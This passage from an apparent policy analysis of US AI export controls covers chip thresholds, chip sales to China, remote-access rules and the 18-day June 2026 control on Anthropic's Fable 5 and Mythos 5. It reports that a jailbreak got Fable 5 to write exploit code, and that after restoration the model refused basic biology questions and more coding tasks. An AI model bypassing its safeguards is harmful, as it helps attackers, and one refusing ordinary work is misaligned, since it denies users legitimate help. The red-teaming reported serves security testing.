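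Under the Third Circuit's test, the university laboratory would have a fair claim, though it might still lose if the government could show a serious danger. A company copying weights to its own data centre abroad would have a poor claim. A licensing system with no deadlines and no access to a court would be easier to challenge, for the reasons given in *Bernstein*, but that opinion is no longer binding.

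Some people argue that a model's outputs are speech, whether or not its weights are. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises a judge who doubted this. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech and that treating them as such would threaten safety laws. This dispute matters most for controls on access, because users of a commercial model usually see its outputs but not its weights.

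Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought a version of this claim on 23 June 2026, when it sued over the order that had cut off its access to the Fable 5 model. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion also called the model "informational materials", which the emergency-powers law, IEEPA, bars the President from restricting. The 2018 Act has no such limit, so this argument would be stronger against a control based on emergency powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued.

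### A limit on the amount of computing

A cap on training compute is harder to attack as a restriction on speech. It would limit how many operations a developer's machines perform, but the developer could still publish its code, its research and the weights of any model it had lawfully trained. The *Bernstein* majority accepted that an ordinary building-permit law is not a prior restraint, even though an official might use it to stop a newspaper from building a printing plant. Such a law applies to everyone who builds and gives officials few chances to censor, and a cap set at a fixed number would give them even fewer.

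The best reply is that a cap would apply specifically to computing that produces systems which write. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although the tax did not refer to what they printed. A developer could argue that computing power is to a language model what ink is to a newspaper. To win, it would probably have to persuade a court that training a model, or at least the model's output, is a form of expression. It would have a stronger case if officials could approve or refuse each large training run at their discretion, because they could then favour developers whose models produced output the officials liked.

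Ordinary administrative law might be a bigger risk to a cap than the First Amendment. The exemption in the 2018 Act covers work done under that Act, which concerns exports. If Congress told an agency to limit domestic training and did not add a similar exemption, developers could ask a judge to examine the agency's evidence for the number it chose and its reasons for changing it. Congress could avoid much of this review by writing the number into the statute, but it would then have to pass a new law to change it.

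## Whether controls hold when few firms make the product: AI chips since 2022

A cap on training compute would limit what developers do with AI chips at home. The United States already limits who can buy the chips abroad, and began restricting exports to China in October 2022. Since then, officials have tightened the control several times, twice let Nvidia sell China a chip they had earlier restricted, and dropped a worldwide extension before enforcing it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, so it has had more at stake than any other exporter.

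### Why chips are easier to control than code

One copy of Phil Zimmermann's encryption program on the Internet could supply the whole world, but every AI chip has to be manufactured, and very few factories can make them. Nvidia relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor.

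Most of these companies are foreign, but under the foreign direct product rule, products they make with American technology or equipment may still need an American licence. The Netherlands and Japan have cooperated more over chips than European governments did when Reagan claimed a similar power over pipeline equipment in 1982. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both restricted other chip-making equipment under American pressure.

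Even so, large numbers of chips have got through. In 2025 CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported that officials estimated TSMC had made more than two million processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) that went to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, despite American restrictions on the company. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, had reportedly placed the orders, but it denied any dealings with Huawei. Commerce responded in January 2025 by telling manufacturers to presume that advanced chips from unapproved designers were controlled AI chips. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

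Finished chips are also valuable for their size, which makes them attractive to smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to judge with much confidence how well the control was working.

### How the rules define a controlled chip

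Commerce first acted by letter. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips now needed licences for China, and on 7 October it published a general rule. A chip came under the rule if it met two conditions. The first was

*trillions of operations per second* × *bits per operation* ≥ 4,800

and the second was a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The A100 could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which comes to 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

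Link speed matters because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Nvidia legally exported two chips with slower links to China. The first, the A800, kept the A100's processor but slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second. The second, the H800, was a version of the faster H100 with less than half the link speed but the same capacity for the arithmetic used in AI.

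On 17 October 2023 Commerce dropped the condition on links. It kept the limit of 4,800, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added lower limits for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could have combined several small chips that each fell below 4,800. Data-centre chips now came under at least a lighter form of control if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

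Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is also below the limit of 3.2. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around her limits to enable AI, she would control it the next day. The H20 went on sale in early 2024, and the Commerce Department did not control it while she was secretary.

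| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025; some licences from August 2025 |
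| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 | Not allowed |

Like MTOPS, TPP leaves out memory speed. When a model generates an answer, the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 had about a seventh of the H100's TPP but faster memory, so it was good for running models but poor for training them.

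The limit of 4,800 TPP has not risen as chips have improved. Nvidia's best chip had 3.3 times the limit in October 2022 and about 7.5 times by 2025. Unlike the computer limits of the 1990s, the chip limits apply mainly to products for data centres, so officials could leave them unchanged and let them become stricter relative to the best chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Biden's officials feared that Chinese companies would get chips through third countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, they announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups.

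| Group | Examples | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Almost no limits |
| Most other countries | Poland, Israel, India, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | National cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Refusal |

The national cap was about 50,000 H100s. Each company could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without counting toward its country's cap, and companies that met American security standards could buy far more. The rule also restricted exports of some model weights.

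Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", and Oracle and the main chip industry association also attacked it. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the single market, because it treated ten EU members as close partners and imposed caps on the other 17. But Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, supported the rule while asking for changes.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day, and during the trip his administration agreed to large chip sales to the Gulf states. The rule had set caps for both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

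Exporters got what they wanted, but they had also opposed the 2022 and 2023 controls on China, which stayed in place. The threat view explains the difference better than exporters' opposition does. Few people in Washington feared Poland or Portugal, so the rule burdened friendly buyers to prevent possible diversion through some of them. It also obstructed deals with the Gulf states.

The foreign-supply view gets less support. Opponents warned that capped countries would turn to Chinese chips, but this was a forecast, like the ones computer makers had used in the 1990s. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. On the day it dropped the rule, BIS also tried to limit foreign supply by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, because Huawei had probably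 relied on American technology to make them.

Its legal form made the Diffusion Rule easy to withdraw, but doesn't explain why officials withdrew it and kept the others. Commerce also imposed the October 2022 China controls by rule, and they have lasted more than four years. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied until BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

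### Selling chips for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed, which TPP had left out. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly argued against the restriction and met Trump in July. Days later the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences. The government issued the first licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the company's revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump said he had asked for 20%.

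Lawyers raised two objections to the charge. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exporters for that reason. The Export Control Reform Act also bars officials from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Defenders of the deal could call the payment voluntary. No court has settled the question, and it is unclear who would sue, since the company best placed to do so obtained its licences by agreeing to pay. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment.

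The government found a legally safer way to collect its share on the next chip. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% cut. Under a January 2026 rule, Commerce considers each sale separately if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and for each product, a company may ship China at most half the computing power it sells to American customers. Because H200s come from Taiwan, they have to enter the United States for testing, so the government could charge the 25% as an import duty, which the Constitution allows.

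The 4,800 TPP limit is still in the regulations, but the control has narrowed because officials may now approve chips with more than four times that TPP. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) says the administration loosened controls with the H200 decision when Congress wanted to tighten them. Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case in early December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

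Exporter pressure and bargaining could both explain these two decisions. Nvidia had lobbied for them, and the H20 reversal reportedly helped the United States obtain Chinese minerals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also gave a strategic reason in July 2025, arguing that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology, while withholding the best chips. The coalition that Hugo Meijer calls "run faster" had made a similar argument in the 1990s.

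The foreign-supply view explains the H20 decision better than the H200 decision. Huawei's Ascend 910C had a TPP of about 12,000, five times the H20's, so Chinese buyers could already get a domestic chip that did more arithmetic, if Huawei could make enough of them. The H200, however, surpassed the 910C in both arithmetic and memory speed.

Chinese regulators then discouraged firms from buying the H20 and questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the chip, which the company denied. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement began to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, after the US government had started granting licences.

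### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese developer that can't import a chip can rent time on one in Malaysia. For years American law allowed this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* reports that BIS concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), committee chair Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

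Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to sell chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such a customer later. Operators that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

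Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it had used 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. A customer renting 760 H800s could do the same work in about five months:

2,790,000 hours ÷ 760 chips ≈ 3,670 hours ≈ 153 days

The threshold therefore allows a project as large as a serious one in 2024, but not one that needs tens of thousands of chips at once. BIS counts data centres together only if they are linked, so a Chinese company might rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unlinked sites. This would help it serve users but not train one large model.

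The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk of diversion, but exempts most sales to American companies there. The Biden administration had capped chip exports to the same five countries. Eighteen months after rejecting the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration had returned to restricting exports to third countries, though to fewer of them than that rule had covered.

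The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. The threat view fits the rule best, since exporters gained nothing from it and the government adopted it during a truce with China. Morrison Foerster adds that the administration expected intense scrutiny from Congress over diversion. The exemption from ordinary rulemaking allowed the rule to take effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards. It would also let a later administration lift the rule just as fast.

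### The chip bills in Congress

Members of Congress who distrusted the executive's decisions tried to write controls into law. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The Act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon reportedly did so privately. Both companies buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, so as users they stood to benefit from the control.

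Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the Act, with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final bill that December, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). This is good evidence for the exporter view, because one company that knew what the control would cost it defeated a measure that had already passed the Senate. But the case doesn't show whether Nvidia could have done this without the White House.

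Chow reports that by July 2026 lawmakers were preparing to add three other bills to the next defence bill, and China's embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that in September Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping while the two leaders met. Hearings on whether Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally then increased support for the bills.

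The hearings focused partly on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert sensitive AI technology to China, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In a statement prepared for his 3 December testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold advanced chips to any company that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*). At the hearing he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

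Senators were also dissatisfied with the officials who run the controls. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Trump called for a "strong, tough, and concise" investigation but said Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

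Scott approved the three bills for inclusion the same week. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. It includes all three:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
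- The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more sales of chip-making equipment.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, said lawmakers had softened the MATCH Act. In his reading, it would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies may now export to China. He also said the bill would order Commerce to require a licence for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

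None of this had become law by 9 December 2026, when the House was expected to vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chances were good. But whether a control attached to a defence bill passes also depends on unrelated disputes. According to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026), the war in Iran was why the House passed its earlier version by only 216 votes to 212 in July, and why Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before.

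Nvidia was the main opponent in both 2025 and 2026 and had an ally in the White House both times, but it succeeded in 2025 and was close to losing in 2026. Chinese chips had not worsened enough in between for foreign supply to explain the change. The perceived threat had grown, and so had distrust of the people meant to guard against it. Congress had reacted to the satellite scandal of 1998 in the same way. But scandal can't be the whole explanation this time, because the chip bills were on their way into the defence bill more than four months before Huang's Senate hearing.

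If the bill passes, legal form will matter more than it has so far. Officials already refuse to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, so its ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop a President from offering the chips to Xi in a bargain, as Trump did with the H20. But unlike the satellite control, the ban on Blackwell-class sales could expire after 18 months.

### Chinese substitutes and the American lead

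Critics say the controls have given Chinese chip makers a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from almost 95% to 50% in four years. By October he put the share at zero. Huang had an interest in saying so, but the critics' argument is plausible, because a Chinese developer that would once have bought Nvidia's chips now buys from Huawei, reports faults to it, and adapts its software to Huawei's design.

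It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. Beijing set targets for making its own chips in 2015 and was already subsidising the industry. It also discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington was willing to license them. China would probably have favoured its own makers to some extent even without American controls, but the controls gave it a stronger reason.

The production figures support the opposite view, that the United States has kept a large lead. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would make 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output would grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's. McGuire supports the controls and helped to write them, so his assumptions deserve some caution. But Kessler's limit of 200,000 chips for 2025 also implies a large gap. At a TPP of 12,000 each, those chips would have supplied 2.4 billion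 TPP. The middle estimate of smuggling in 2024, 140,000 chips, comes to 2.2 billion if they were all of the H100's class. On these rough figures, smugglers brought in almost as much computing power in 2024 as Huawei could produce in 2025.

By the end of 2025, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for delivery in 2026. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026.

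| | Chips | TPP each | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered for 2026 | 2,000,000 | 15,800 | 31.6 |
| 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026 | 600,000 | 12,000 | 7.2 |

Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so the first total may be inflated. Even half that total would be more than twice Huawei's planned output of its best chip.

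Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and does more arithmetic than Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwell chips, but uses roughly four times the electricity. Linking chips undermines this control less than it undermined the 1990s limits on computers, because 200,000 chips would fill only about 520 such systems.

Huawei's plans suggest how long the lead in individual chips might last. In September 2025 it announced the Ascend 960 for late 2027 and the Ascend 970 for late 2028. Their announced speeds imply TPPs of about 16,000 and 32,000, respectively. The 960 would match Nvidia's H100 five years after the H100 began shipping. The 970 would still fall a little short of the B200 about four years after the B200 appeared.

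A lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and the model came close enough to the best American ones to alarm investors. Some commentators took this as proof that the controls had failed, though DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company but the bans on advanced chips were. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

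The foreign-supply view therefore predicts that the core control will last for some years. When it ends might depend more on machines than on chip designs, because Chinese manufacturers lack the extreme ultraviolet machines they need to catch up with TSMC. A laboratory in Shenzhen reportedly completed a prototype of one in early 2025. The Chinese government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If Congress enacts the Blackwell ban in December 2026, the first 18 months will end in June 2028, before the Ascend 970 is due and possibly before any Chinese machine can replace ASML's.

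## Whether access to AI models can be controlled: the 18-day control of June 2026

China needs advanced factories to replace an American chip, but a trained AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Many more people use a model by sending requests over the internet to the developer's computers, without holding the file. In January 2025 the US government issued a control on model files, but dropped it before any company had to comply. In June 2026 it restricted the use of two models for 18 days.

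### The 2025 control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule capped chip exports and also restricted the export of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that officials expected advanced models to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and to support powerful cyberattacks.

The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters needed permission to send such weights to a broad set of countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The control also reached some weights that foreign developers produced on chips made with American technology. But it left a great deal free:

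- Developers could still publish weights for anyone to download.
- Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights under a licence exception, though not to countries under an American arms embargo.
- Data centres could let customers use a controlled model through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which other software sends it requests.

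The rule therefore restricted who could hold the file and mostly did not restrict its use. Officials still worried that someone might extract the weights through an interface. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required approved data centres to limit how much data each interface could send out, with extra precautions if the full weights could be transferred out within six months. Transferring a one-terabyte file in that time requires only about 63 kilobytes a second.

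The control on model weights ended in May 2025 along with the chip caps, which had drawn most of the opposition, so its end is weak evidence about whether a control on weights alone would last.

### From release to shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion LegalTech in its suit over the control.

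Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had given the government a preview, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

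Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. It did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane.

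Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Many requests also come from other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that internal tools and autonomous agents can call a model automatically, so an employer may have to work out which foreign employees are using it indirectly. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening.

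Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so probably far fewer people had come to depend on it.

### How an is-informed letter works

BIS normally controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also use an existing rule to send one company an is-informed letter. Some export regulations restrict sales to dangerous users, such as foreign military-intelligence services, and let BIS notify a company that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk of reaching them. The company then immediately needs a licence for those exports. Because BIS is applying a published regulation to one firm, it does not issue a draft or invite comments.

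Commerce can also require a licence by letter without formal approval from the departments that review licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that officials had not carried out an interagency review of the Anthropic letter and did not have to.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter, and both are open to question. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said this provision requires (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model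 Export Controls* (2026)).

More fundamentally, a company may not be exporting anything when its model answers a question. BIS had long advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

To apply the deemed-export rule, Commerce would have to show that letting someone use a model "releases" its technology, even though the user never sees the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce would reply that a rival could send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay argues against this reply that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though programmers can reconstruct source code from it with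 enough effort.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the narrower argument that an answer might count as controlled technology if it helps someone carry out a cyberattack. But this would more easily support a limit on particular answers than a ban on all foreign use, unless Commerce could show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion dropped its suit after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again without facing an adverse precedent.

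### The partial permission and the withdrawal

Lutnick eased the control on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations that officials had approved, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick could change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained blocked (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)), even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

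On 30 June, a third letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 for users worldwide the next day.

### Why the government withdrew the control

Lutnick attributed the easing to progress in daily talks and to Anthropic's commitments. The administration described the control as a last resort. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled a "cyber weapon". Semafor reports another concern, that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That would help explain why officials began with a list of American institutions.

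Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

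The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but some outsiders agreed with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank, reports that the researchers' successful prompt amounted to "fix this code", a routine request from people who defend software. The security expert Katie Moussouris reviewed the research for Anthropic and concluded that the control harmed American cybersecurity.

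Critics of the order focused more on its breadth. It targeted foreign adversaries but also cut off American companies and allied governments, many of which wanted the models for defence. Rozenshtein predicted on 15 June that the government would want a quick settlement, because a long ban could reduce confidence in the American AI industry.

The government's account fits the timing, since Fable 5 returned only after the new classifier was ready and Anthropic had given its undertakings. But if weaker models could already do what the Amazon researchers demonstrated, blocking that one technique removed little danger. The undertakings and the mounting cost of the shutdown explain the withdrawal more convincingly. It is hard to say which mattered more, because Commerce never published criteria for lifting the control, even though the four House members had asked for them.

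Foreign availability can't explain why the control ended when it did, because Anthropic argued on the first evening that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the control stayed in force for more than two weeks after that.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments. Anthropic would detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The company described its plans in more detail:

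- It would give government evaluators expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and assign staff to help test them.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for testing.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

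Anthropic also began drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker more ability than existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, or was easy to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have helped both sides settle their disagreement before the government imposed a control.

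The licence requirement ended, but part of the control continued as an agreement between Anthropic and the government. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing one and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The agreement also covers future models, whereas the June order named only two models.

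Anthropic's concession was smaller than the list suggests, because the company had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. It also had commercial reasons to cooperate. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to go public and that investors would worry that the government could switch off its products.

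Foreign customers regained access, but to a somewhat more limited product. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints that the restored Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

### Compared with other controls

| Control | Legal form | Time until withdrawal or first loosening | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Letter | 18 days, with partial relief after 14 | Anthropic and all users of the two models |
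| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Agency rule | About six weeks | Exporters and subsidiaries of blacklisted firms |
| Nvidia's H20 chip, April 2025 | Letter | About four months | Nvidia and its Chinese customers |
| Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, August 2022 | Letter, then agency rule | Licence still needed for China after four years | Nvidia and its Chinese customers |
| Satellites, March 1999 | Statute | Nearly 14 years until the President regained authority | American makers and their foreign customers |

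Commerce began three of these controls by letter, and one of them has lasted more than four years. A control imposed by letter is easy to withdraw, but officials may choose to keep it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters often come before broader public restrictions, as the 2022 chip letter did.

The number of people hurt at home better explains the difference. Americans could still buy an H100 after Commerce restricted sales to China, and some may have found it easier to get one. The Anthropic order took the product away from American customers too, so foreign and domestic users had the same complaint on the same day. The encryption limits of the 1990s also affected what Americans could buy, but gradually, and encryption users needed years to organise.

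### New orders, standing rules and open models

By early December 2026, no similar order against another developer was publicly known. This is limited evidence that none was issued, because is-informed letters are confidential and a company might obey one quietly. The government also found that it could get a developer to restrict access without an order. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

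Kessler told the House hearing in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. A control that lasted 18 days may therefore influence releases for much longer, even though the executive order calls its process voluntary.

A standing rule on access to models would be more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category on the Commerce list to publish a control with technical limits, so that developers would know which models worried the government. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers chips but not models. Officials can count chips and check who rents them more easily than they can establish the nationality of everyone who sends a model a question.

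Open-weight models limit what any control on access can achieve. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot cut them off even if a government orders it to. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government evaluators tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results.

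| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code they chose by exploiting a browser component, out of 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated company network, out of 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

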